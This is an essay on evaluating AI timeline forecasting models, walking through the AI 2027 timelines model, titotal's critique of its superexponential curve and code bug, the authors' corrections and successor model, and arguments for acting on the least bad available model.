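# Judging AI risk forecasts when critics offer no better forecast

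## What is being judged, and why the usual test is missing

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI want to know when a dangerous system might arrive and how likely it is to do serious harm. Some build forecasting models, which are explicit sets of assumptions and calculations that turn inputs into a prediction, usually with probabilities. A timelines model is a forecasting model that predicts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People build these models quickly, from few data points, while the technology is still changing. Critics have easily found faults in them but have had much more trouble producing anything better, and some decline to try.

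Suppose someone is choosing a career in AI policy in the summer of 2025. If human-level AI is a few years away, it may make sense to go into state politics or work with whatever administration is in office. If it is thirty years away, spending a decade building expertise in industry or at a federal institution looks wiser. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this choice and adds that a compromise between the two paths probably does badly in either case. One of the few serious attempts to put probabilities on the dates was the timelines model published with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The pseudonymous physicist titotal had just found serious faults in that model, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and had refused to propose another. This person has to choose a career before a better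 model is available, and so must decide whether to use the faulty one anyway.

### The parts of a forecasting model

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, contains a small timelines model. Its data are time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, here 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours, not to how long the system can work alone. The model's main structural assumption (a choice about its form rather than its numerical inputs) is that the horizon doubles at a fixed interval, so its logarithm rises in a straight line with release date. The parameters are the height and slope of that line. The paper fits them once to AI models released since 2019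 and once to those released since 2023.

The output is a set of dates on which the line crosses a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). To get a distribution for each date, the authors resample the AI systems in their data 10,000 times and report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This range reflects only the uncertainty from which systems happened to be in the sample. It leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, as the authors point out, and the chance that the line bends.

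Some arithmetic with round numbers shows why the difference between parameters and structure matters. A horizon of one hour has to double seven times to reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. At seven months per doubling, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, that takes 49 months. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the write-up of the AI 2027 model, cites three and a half months per doubling for 2024 onward, which shortens the wait to 24.5 months. This is a disagreement about a parameter, the doubling time, and a few more years of data should narrow it.

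If the first doubling still takes seven months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and seven doublings take about 36.5 months. After two doublings, the steady and accelerating curves are less than a month apart (14 months against 13.3), so it is hard to tell them apart from early data. After seven, they are more than a year apart. A modeller who picks one of these curves is relying mostly on an argument about how AI progress works, and only a little on the data.

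People can also agree on a model's structure and disagree about its inputs. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, forecasters at FutureSearch endorsed and used one of the AI 2027 model's two methods. With their own estimates, they got a median of 2032, while Lifland's was 2028.

Trend-based models of this sort are one of three main kinds. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, defended the approach in *Beyond The Last Horizon* by arguing that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". Compute-based models estimate how much computation human-level ability requires, often by reference to the brain, and then project when developers will have that much. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, gave a median date of around 2050. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario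 Analysis*, that modest changes to Cotra's biological estimates can move the date by decades.

The remaining kind is a chain of conditional probabilities, which breaks a catastrophe into steps and multiplies the probability of each step given the ones before it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six premises. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks. He gave an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them, and a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive to deploy. Those three multiply to about 21%. The other three premises lowered the total to roughly 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022.

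Most of these numbers are not based on a data series, and Carlsmith asked readers to treat them as very tentative. He also cautioned that the final probability may depend on how many steps the author happens to write down. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and ten premises at a cautious 90% each multiply to 35%.

### Why the score comes too late

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. We can't learn much about the forecaster from one day, but we can from all hundred, and statisticians have good ways to score such records. The method also works for some AI questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the combined forecasts of users on Metaculus, a forecasting website, have a strong record on resolved questions.

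Checking forecasts against outcomes works far less well when there is only one question. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that a dangerous system will arrive by a certain date, and another gives 50%. The date passes and nothing arrives. The first forecaster had put 90% on that result and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the first by 1.8 to 1. Someone who began undecided between them should now be only about 64% confident in the first. If the same thing happened on twenty independent questions, the odds would exceed 100,000 to 1, but AI risk provides only one such question.

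Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Its arrival is a one-time event that has not happened, so no one has a track record of predicting it. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his cutoff partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. This is good practice, but a score in 2070 cannot help people who must decide now. If the catastrophe does occur, there may be no one able to score the forecast.

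A forecaster who is good at predicting next year's benchmark results is worth hearing on AGI, but it's unclear how much to trust them. The RAND review warns that this skill may not transfer. It cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-run questions, still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate. At least one group must be far off, and we can't tell which from their records on other questions.

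Modellers can also test a model against past data. In a backtest, they check whether the model reproduces data from before the forecast was made. In a related check, they hold back recent data and see whether the earlier trend predicted them. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes a check of the second kind and rightly concedes that it "cannot validate the future path". A trend that has held for six years may not hold for the next five doublings, which are the ones that matter here. The check is still worth running, because a failure would need explaining. But the data series are short, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the evidence for faster growth since 2024 comes from few data points.

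Capability measures also become less informative as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the human expert level of around 90%. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely separates them. Time horizons have a similar ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's own fitting rule and omits every system with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. Both measures therefore provide little or no useful data on the most capable systems, where forecasters would most like to have it.

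A forecasting model may be replaced before its predictions can be checked against outcomes. Eight months after AI 2027 appeared, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced AI 2027's timelines model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. Much of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. Replacing a model is the responsible thing to do when modellers change their minds, but anyone who had planned around the first version had to revise the plan before 2027 began.

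Intermediate milestones can be checked sooner and provide some evidence, but decisions may be needed even earlier. Under the shortest timelines that Sarma and colleagues consider credible, people may have to make the most consequential choices before the main disputes about AI progress are resolved.

### The epidemic comparison

The usual comparison is with the epidemic models of early 2020, which put people in roughly the same position. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) lists what made COVID-19 hard to forecast: scientists had limited knowledge of how the new virus behaved, the data were possibly unreliable and unrepresentative, and people who acted on a forecast could make it false. Each of these problems has a counterpart in AI. The two men in the title both thought that forecasting had failed, but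 they drew opposite lessons. Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, held that policymakers needed forecasts and had received bad ones, too pessimistic to support decisions costing billions. Taleb, who writes on extreme risks, thought it a mistake to base the decision on a single-valued forecast. He wanted every effort to go into stopping the spread, because nobody could measure the uncertainty and the harms were so lopsided.

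The comparison is imperfect because epidemiologists could learn from earlier epidemics, while AGI has no precedent. But COVID-19 deaths were reported every week, so the 2020 models could be checked quickly. We can look up who was right about the virus and, to some extent, about how to treat a bad model.

### What accepting a model can mean

Disputes about faulty models often go wrong because "accepting" a model can mean several things. A person may believe its output, so that if the model's median is 2028, theirs is too. Or they may only give it some weight. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and gives one-quarter weight to a model that puts it at 50%, ends up at 20%, which is double their original estimate but still far below the model's.

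Publishing a model is also different from believing it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a wrong answer at length is how to get thoughtful criticism, which then makes the model less wrong. On this view, a modeller can reasonably publish a model they expect to abandon. People can also act on a model without believing it, just as most people who buy fire insurance expect their house not to burn down.

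The exchange over AI 2027 shows that two people can both reject a forecast's conclusions and still disagree about whether to act on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay by someone who works on AI governance, calls titotal's technical criticisms sharp and well warranted. On an earlier look at the simulation code, the essayist had set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero because that part of the model seemed suspect. The essay rejects the forecast's conclusions but calls the forecast immensely useful, and argues that flawed forecasts of this kind can support reasonable action. titotal does not believe the output either, and has no objection to toy models as an intellectual exercise, but objects most to people basing life decisions on them.

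These two largely agree about whether to believe the model but disagree about whether anyone should act on it, and finding another bug in the code would not settle that disagreement.

There are three main positions on what to do instead. The first is to use the least bad of the existing models, however poor it is, on the grounds that anyone who rejects it will rely on an unstated model that is probably worse. The second is that a model should be trusted only on its own merits, so a critic who shows that it falls short may reject it without offering a replacement. The third is to judge the model by the decision it serves, asking whether its faults would change what the decision-maker should do.

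## The AI 2027 timelines model and the critique of it

To apply any of these positions to AI 2027, we need to know what the timelines model calculated and which of its faults changed the result. The code is only about 300 lines long, and a patient reader can check much of it on paper.

Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to predict when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, which they defined as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents have to carry out experiments but don't have to choose which ones are worth running.

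The forecasters estimated the date by two methods, one that extends the trend in time horizons and one that adds up the remaining obstacles.

### Extending the time horizon

METR had measured the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at 15 minutes. The simpler method starts there and works out how long the horizon will take to reach the length that a superhuman coder needs. These were the main inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

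| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential, subexponential growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
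| Companies' lead over their public releases | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speed of algorithmic research once the coder exists | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

All horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland's ten years is far longer than Jurkovic's six weeks or so. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could probably automate the company's coding. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people who set the human times were less expert, and less familiar with the code, than a company's own engineers. Lifland raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale to account for these differences.

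The program then draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. It draws most values from lognormal distributions, meaning the values' logarithms follow a bell curve. These distributions have long upper tails, so a few draws give very late dates. The spread of the results comes from the forecasters' ranges for the inputs. The starting horizon had no range, although METR's measurement had error bars.

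The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research on the way. It treats half of AI progress as coming from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and only the algorithmic half speeds up. If x is the fraction of the distance already covered, the April code set the speed of algorithmic research at

m(x) = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

with Lifland's numbers. The overall pace is the average of m and 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, m is 3.06, so AI as a whole advances about twice as fast as it did in 2024.

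With Lifland's median inputs, going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months on the exponential curve and 37 on the superexponential curve. Adding four months for cost and speed gives 77 and 41 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The research speed-up cuts these to about 40 and 21 months, and the companies' lead takes another month off each. Counting from April 2025, the superhuman coder arrives in mid-2028 on the exponential curve and around the end of 2026 on the superexponential curve. These rough results are close to the dates AI Futures Project later gave for the two runs, September 2028 and January 2027.

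The choice of curve moves the date by roughly a year and a half. In the exponential run, the research speed-up makes the date three years earlier, so it is at least as important, but it got much less attention in the dispute that followed.

When all the inputs varied, Lifland's median was August 2027, and the 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also 2027, and the range ended in 2033.

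### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has scored both humans and AI systems. The forecasters estimated when AI would average 1.5 on five of the seven tasks, which is roughly what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 0.6.

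An AI that reaches 1.5 would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's medians were 18 months for handling month-long tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for working on several projects at once, 1.7 for a company's specialised work, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything the list had missed. The program adds these up and applies the research speed-up. It also slows progress from about 2029, when the forecasters expected investment growth to slow.

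Lifland's medians sum to about 42 months, while those of FutureSearch's forecasters, who used the same method, sum to about 75. This gap accounts for much of the difference between their dates. They disagreed most about working without feedback, for which FutureSearch estimated 18 months and Lifland estimated 6.

These estimates are judgments, not measurements. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed three ranges, multiplied them with the help of the language model o3-mini, got 0.8 to 45 months, and decided this seemed about right. He did this openly, and it's hard to see what data he could have used instead. But a reader who sees the smooth final probability curve may not realise how much of it came from such judgments.

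The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand for things outside the model. Lifland moved his final median to 2030 and Jurkovic his to 2028. FutureSearch added about a year. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists the reasons as government intervention, geopolitical trouble, and companies that stumble or have other priorities.

### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal went through both the write-up and the code in June 2025. His best-known objection is to the superexponential curve, which the write-up described in a sentence and never gave as an equation.

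Call the first doubling time T0 and suppose that each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction a. The doublings take T0, T0(1 − a), T0(1 − a)², and so on. This is a geometric series, so the time for n doublings is

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero, so t never exceeds T0/a. The model used a = 0.1 and a median T0 of 4.5 months, so the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

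To get the horizon at time t, solve for n and substitute it into H = H0 × 2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when the term in brackets reaches zero at 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the formula returned a complex number.

This alone doesn't invalidate the model. The simulation stops when the horizon reaches the threshold, so the curve could be treated as an approximation that only has to work up to that point, as titotal acknowledged. But the curve's shape means that some disagreements have almost no effect on the forecast. Lifland's threshold is about eighty times as long as Jurkovic's. Using the longer threshold adds 28 months on the exponential curve, but less than 8 on the superexponential one.

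The starting value matters even less. The limit T0/a doesn't contain H0, so an AI becomes infinitely capable on the same day whether its starting horizon is tiny or large. Reddit user mambo-12345 tested this in the actual simulation by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

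Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, answered this in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). In their view, the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. By the formula above, a curve with 4.5-month doublings at 15 minutes would have 16-year doublings at 15 nanoseconds, and would take about 160 years to climb from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes.

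That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the value of a, which the April model fixed at 10% in every superexponential run. With Lifland's threshold and no research speed-up, the wait is 51 months if a is 5%, 37 months if it is 10% and 28 months if it is 15%. There was no good reason to treat a as known, and titotal was right to be surprised that the model fixed it.

### Whether doublings should get easier

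The April text gave several reasons to expect acceleration. The doubling time since 2024 seemed shorter than the long-run average. For humans, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than moving from one day to two. The authors also suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and that adjusting for this would make the trend look more superexponential.

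The last argument was a mistake. If earlier models were held longer before release, the real gaps between models were longer than the gaps between their release dates, so recent progress was slower than it looked. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted this and withdrew the argument. titotal also pointed out that a recent speed-up could be a temporary bump or a move to a faster but steady trend, and they agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence.

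So the case for the curve rests on conceptual arguments from Lifland and Kokotajlo. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI that beats humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They also argued that long tasks rely on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another better than the specialised knowledge that short tasks need.

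titotal replied to an earlier version of this by looking at the far end of the curve. On the median settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. In that time the company would have little new computing power, data or staff, and the research speed-up is in a separate part of the model. What would cause the improvement? He suspected that the authors were borrowing an intuition about people, who learn on the job during a long project. A model would need retraining to do the same.

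The argument from infinite horizons seems sound if we accept the human-based definition, but it only shows that growth must accelerate eventually, and the forecast depended on it accelerating soon. When Lifland thought about coding projects he had done, his intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. More than half the doublings between 15 minutes and ten years come before the horizon reaches a working month. If acceleration began only at that point, the climb would take about 65 months instead of 37, which is much closer to the 73 months on the exponential curve.

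Lifland accepted that his function was probably too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple. He and Kokotajlo also concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, so the two sides were further apart on this point after the critique.

### The fit to past data

titotal also ran a backtest with Jurkovic's median inputs and found that the exponential version fitted METR's history loosely and the superexponential version fitted it badly. Even the version labelled exponential was bending upwards, because the research speed-up applied to every run. The write-up had not made this clear.

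The model's formula for how much AI speeds up AI progress looked worse. It put the pace of progress at around 0.6 when run back to 2022, against about 1.1 in 2025, where 1 is the pace without AI tools. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. A reader of the critique objected that values below 1 are meaningless, because researchers would have worked without tools that didn't help. This is true, but the formula should then never give a value below 1.

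The authors found that the code did not interpolate the research speedup as Lifland had intended. He had meant to interpolate the gain over unaided research, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the end, and then add 1 to get the speed multiplier. The code interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway to a superhuman coder, this gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Progress that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace takes about 31 calendar months in the coded version and about 39 in the intended one. In the full simulation, the bug had made the median about nine months too early.

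Once they corrected it, the speed-up had sensible values for past dates, and the superexponential curve fitted the old data much better while the exponential one fitted worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that they "got lucky", since they hadn't run the check before publishing. They also gave little weight to the oldest models because METR tested these on a different kind of task, which may be reasonable. But a basic backtest would probably have exposed the bug before the forecast reached a large audience.

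### The benchmark fit and the graph

The RE-Bench part of the model had a different problem. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far and projected that AI would reach a score of 1.5 some time in 2026. titotal found that the simulation didn't include this calculation. It used date ranges the forecasters had entered by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

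At first he called this a falsehood because he believed the write-up had left those ranges out. He later corrected himself and apologised. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (2025), as first posted in April, gives both ranges in a table just below the curve. He still thought the text implied that the curve fed the simulation, and the authors agreed that they should have said they had adjusted its result by judgment.

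The trend in the scores contributed little anyway, because it is very hard to tell where an S-curve will level off before it starts to. The authors assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 made little difference. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the fit showed AI already close to its maximum, and with a ceiling of 1.4 it would never reach 1.5. The authors replied that it makes no sense to accept a ceiling of 0.5 when reference solutions score 1.0. They are right, but this means that the ceiling came from their knowledge of the tasks.

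The graph that most people saw didn't come from the model. Lifland confirmed that the team had drawn it to give a rough sense of the forecast. It appeared on AI 2027's website and showed a curve of rising time horizons, with a caption saying each doubling gets 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%. The graph also left out METR's two earliest data points and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the text of AI 2027, had shared later versions and compared new AI systems with the curve. After plotting simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent them, and the authors apologised.

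This fault doesn't change any of the dates in the forecast, but it may have misled more people than the bug did. When a new system fell near the line, readers could easily take that as evidence that the model was right.

### Six curves through the same points

Even a correctly coded and honestly drawn model would have faced the problem that METR's series had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could see almost no difference in how well they matched. The AI 2027 type of superexponential curve becomes infinite by 2030, while the other curve, which he called "quadexp", gives a horizon of a few months in 2030.

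He then drew six curves, explained why each might be right, and read off when each would cross the two forecasters' thresholds. He endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, with each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
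| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at about 10 hours | Never | Never |

Some of these need special pleading, such as ignoring all the data before 2024, and he chose the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily. But the table shows how little anyone could conclude from the data in mid-2025. Someone who prefers one row has to argue for it on other grounds, and the quality of those arguments matters more than how well the row fits the data.

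Lifland and Kokotajlo said they liked this section and would happily have published it on their own blog. They had never claimed that the data supported only one curve. They thought a forecaster should include every factor that seems important, even without data to estimate it, and then use judgment to adjust the results. titotal thought each addition to a model needs its own justification, and that with so few data points, extra parameters make it easy to build in the answer one expects. He preferred METR's decision to fit only a plain exponential.

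### What the authors changed

Lifland had already begun to revise the model before the critique appeared. His May 2025 version, which followed suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the gaps method's from December 2028 to March 2030. It also let superexponential growth begin partway through a run, and made this more likely as the horizon gets longer. titotal found this delayed start bizarre, because it meant the recent speed-up no longer supported the curve. But the change fits Lifland's view that the argument for easier doublings is stronger for long tasks.

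The biggest change in that version was a correction for diminishing returns to research, where each further improvement takes more work than the last. The April model had not properly allowed for this. The correction, which was unrelated to the curve, delayed the time-horizon median by about 13 months. The changes to when the superexponential curve starts added 5 months, and the uncertainty about *a* added 1.

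When the critique came out in June, Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that it wouldn't significantly change their overall median, then added a note that it might. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty for finding mistakes. Fixing the interpolation bug moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. In total, the corrections delayed that median by 27 months, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

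The authors consider revisions of this size normal in a young field. They disagreed that the model was bad and called it the least bad one available, but in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. Lifland had earlier hesitated to add one in case some readers concluded that the model was useless.

The successor that AI Futures Project released that month uses one model in place of the two methods. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The old model measured progress crudely, in months at the 2024 pace. The new one calculates effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by improvements in software efficiency. The time horizon grows with effective compute, so it grows more slowly if investment or hiring slows. Research in the model now depends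 on computing power for experiments as well as on labour, so extra AI coders help less when there aren't enough chips to test their ideas.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model puts the arrival of a superhuman coder, the old model's milestone, in December 2031. That is almost five years later than in the old model's superexponential run, which gave January 2027. About two of those years come from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, one from counting experiment compute, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from new parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon.

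The new model keeps the superexponential curve. Its median estimate is that each doubling takes 8% less progress than the one before, compared with 10% in the old model. The total progress needed for infinitely many doublings is therefore still finite, but it is now 12.5 times the progress needed for the first doubling instead of 10 times.

One of the AI 2027 authors commented under titotal's critique that people hated this curve even though it barely affected the result, and that he could have avoided much of the criticism by using a faster exponential. His claim about the curve's small effect had some merit for the gaps method, where the horizon had less far to grow, but it is much less plausible for the new model. Kokotajlo found that switching to a pure exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the automated coder by five years to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model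 predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model and says that the one controlling this acceleration could by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The curve probably matters more in the new model because AI speeds up research less, so more of the horizon's growth has to come from the curve.

Kokotajlo was uneasy about relying so heavily on METR's trend and said he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up working programmers, but that no one had measured this regularly. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a later revision of the same model, adds evidence on that speed-up and on AI companies' revenue, and gives slightly earlier dates.

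## The case for using the least bad model

In their reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo called their timelines model the least bad one available, meaning better than its existing rivals, and challenged others to surpass it. They don't claim that it is good by the standards of physics. Defenders of this position think decision-makers should use such a model, despite its faults, until someone builds a better one. They have four main arguments, some for publishing a model and some for acting on it, and it is easy to mistake a good reason to publish for a good reason to act.

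### Everyone already has a model

When titotal objected to people basing life decisions on shoddy toy models, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which less shoddy ones to use instead. The question is fair, because someone choosing a career in the summer of 2025 will end up choosing something, and any choice will suit some AGI dates better than others.

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model in their head. They haven't written down its assumptions, checked that these are consistent, or compared them with data. When people ask Epstein, who builds computer models of epidemics and societies, whether he can validate his model, he asks them the same about theirs. He can at least vary the inputs of a written model over a wide range to see which ones matter, and he doesn't see how anyone could do that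 with a mental model.

A choice implies a belief about how likely the outcomes are. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a career planned around early AGI is worth 10 if AGI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while a slower career is worth 1 if AGI comes early and 8 if it comes late. The two are equally good when the chance of early AGI is 40%, so someone who takes the slower path is acting as if the chance is below 40%, even if they have never thought of a number.

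Mowshowitz argued, against titotal, that people can't put off their decisions, so an attempt like AI 2027 should be compared with whatever they would otherwise use, which is usually something they made up. He added that most claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the scrutiny titotal gave AI 2027. He accepted that a model must also meet some minimum standard to be useful, and thought this one did.

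People who reject the AI 2027 model still have some view of their own, even if it is only an unwritten intuition. That intuition may be better than the written model. The forum reader who questioned titotal said only that intuition has no special status. It has to be compared with models like AI 2027's, and the reader accepted that it may turn out to be better.

Lifland's own practice suggests that a forecaster's judgment is sometimes better than his written model. In April 2025 he moved his final answer to 2030, later than either of his methods gave, and his judgment turned out closer to his later models than his first model was. Nobody can check any of these dates against reality yet, but he overruled his model by a year or more, so he clearly doesn't think a written model is always better than judgment.

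The unwritten model can also be much less specific. The person who takes the slower career only has to believe that the chance of early AGI is below 40%. That takes less evidence than a full probability distribution over dates, and someone could reasonably believe it while having no idea whether the median is 2035 or 2060.

### A rough answer in time

If a decision can't wait, a rough forecast today may be worth more than a careful one next year. The best-known statement of this comes from Chris Whitty, later England's chief medical officer during the COVID-19 pandemic, who wrote in *What makes an academic paper useful for health policy?* (2015) that an 80% right paper before a decision is worth ten 95% right papers after it. Governments often settle complicated questions in days or weeks, too quickly to start collecting evidence once a question has come up. Epidemic modellers took the remark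 seriously, and *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (2021) quotes it in full.

Whitty's example was a 2014 model of Ebola in West Africa. It was wrong about which countries would suffer most, but it showed very clearly what would happen if cases kept compounding, and it helped bring about an international response that was already late. The model was useful because its main conclusion didn't depend on the details it got wrong.

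It's harder to say that AI 2027's message didn't depend on the faulty parts of its model. If the message was a date, it did, since the corrections moved one median by 27 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo would say the message was that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. That claim held up better, because the corrected time-horizon method still gave it a probability of about 30%.

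Whitty also attached the condition that authors make clear how the rush has weakened their methods. The AI 2027 website described the forecast as a best guess, and the timelines write-up displayed three sets of results that differed by years. But the April version of the write-up fell short of Whitty's condition because it didn't say prominently that many of the inputs were intuitive estimates. The authors added a disclaimer to that effect only in December 2025, eight months after publication.

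His remark is also hard to apply to AI. He could call a paper 80% right because other researchers would eventually produce a version that was 95% right and compare the two. Nobody knows how right any AGI forecast is, and if the rough one is 20% right, it may be better to make the decision without it.

### Showing the working

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave reasoning transparency as one of their main reasons for publishing. They wanted readers to see where the dates in AI 2027 came from, even if the modelling had serious flaws, so that others could criticise it or build on it. Criticism would help even if the critics didn't want to build anything better, because Lifland and Kokotajlo hoped to surpass their own work every year.

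The model's history supports this case, because people could check its formulas and code in a way they can't check a hunch. titotal showed that the horizon formula reaches infinity, and the authors found the interpolation bug in the code. FutureSearch's forecasters put their own estimates into the same structure and learned that they disagreed mostly about a few of the gaps. Similarly, Whitty recommends that anyone who models for governments let readers change the assumptions they don't accept, especially those that most affect the result.

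Writing the model down also changed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team set the scenario's dates, and he moved it to 2028 before publication, in significant part because of the timelines model. Lifland's dates got earlier and then later as he worked on it. If the two had only been justifying what they already believed, we would expect their forecasts to have changed less.

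The economist Tyler Cowen thought the critique vindicated his long-standing view that people who warn of AI doom should submit their work to traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that this *was* peer review, and that it had worked.

Openness was slow to expose the model's bug, though. The team had shared the timelines write-up with people who reviewed drafts of the scenario, but Lifland thought almost none of them had looked at it. FutureSearch's forecasters did examine it, mainly to estimate its inputs. No reviewer raised the problems titotal later found. At first, titotal was happy to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail. He opened the code only after AI 2027 kept spreading and a video about it drew millions of views. A bug in an equally open but less famous model could have gone unnoticed for years.

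Transparency also requires the conclusions to come from the published model, and here they only partly did. By Kokotajlo's account, the team first chose 2027 based on his own median, which rested on arguments about training AI agents and on a crude early version of the gaps method. The later model was mostly a check. If it had made 2027 look implausible, they would have rewritten the scenario, but when it pointed to 2028 they left the dates alone because rewriting would have been a lot of work. This is a sensible way to use a model, but it means that refuting all of the code would refute only some of the team's reasons for its dates.

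All of this makes a strong case for publishing a forecast but a weaker one for acting on it, because criticism improves later versions. Someone who planned their life around the April 2025 forecast relied on a version that still had the bug.

### Factors without data

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended including factors they had no data on, whereas titotal preferred a plain exponential. The argument for including such factors is that a forecaster who leaves one out for lack of data is implicitly estimating its size as zero.

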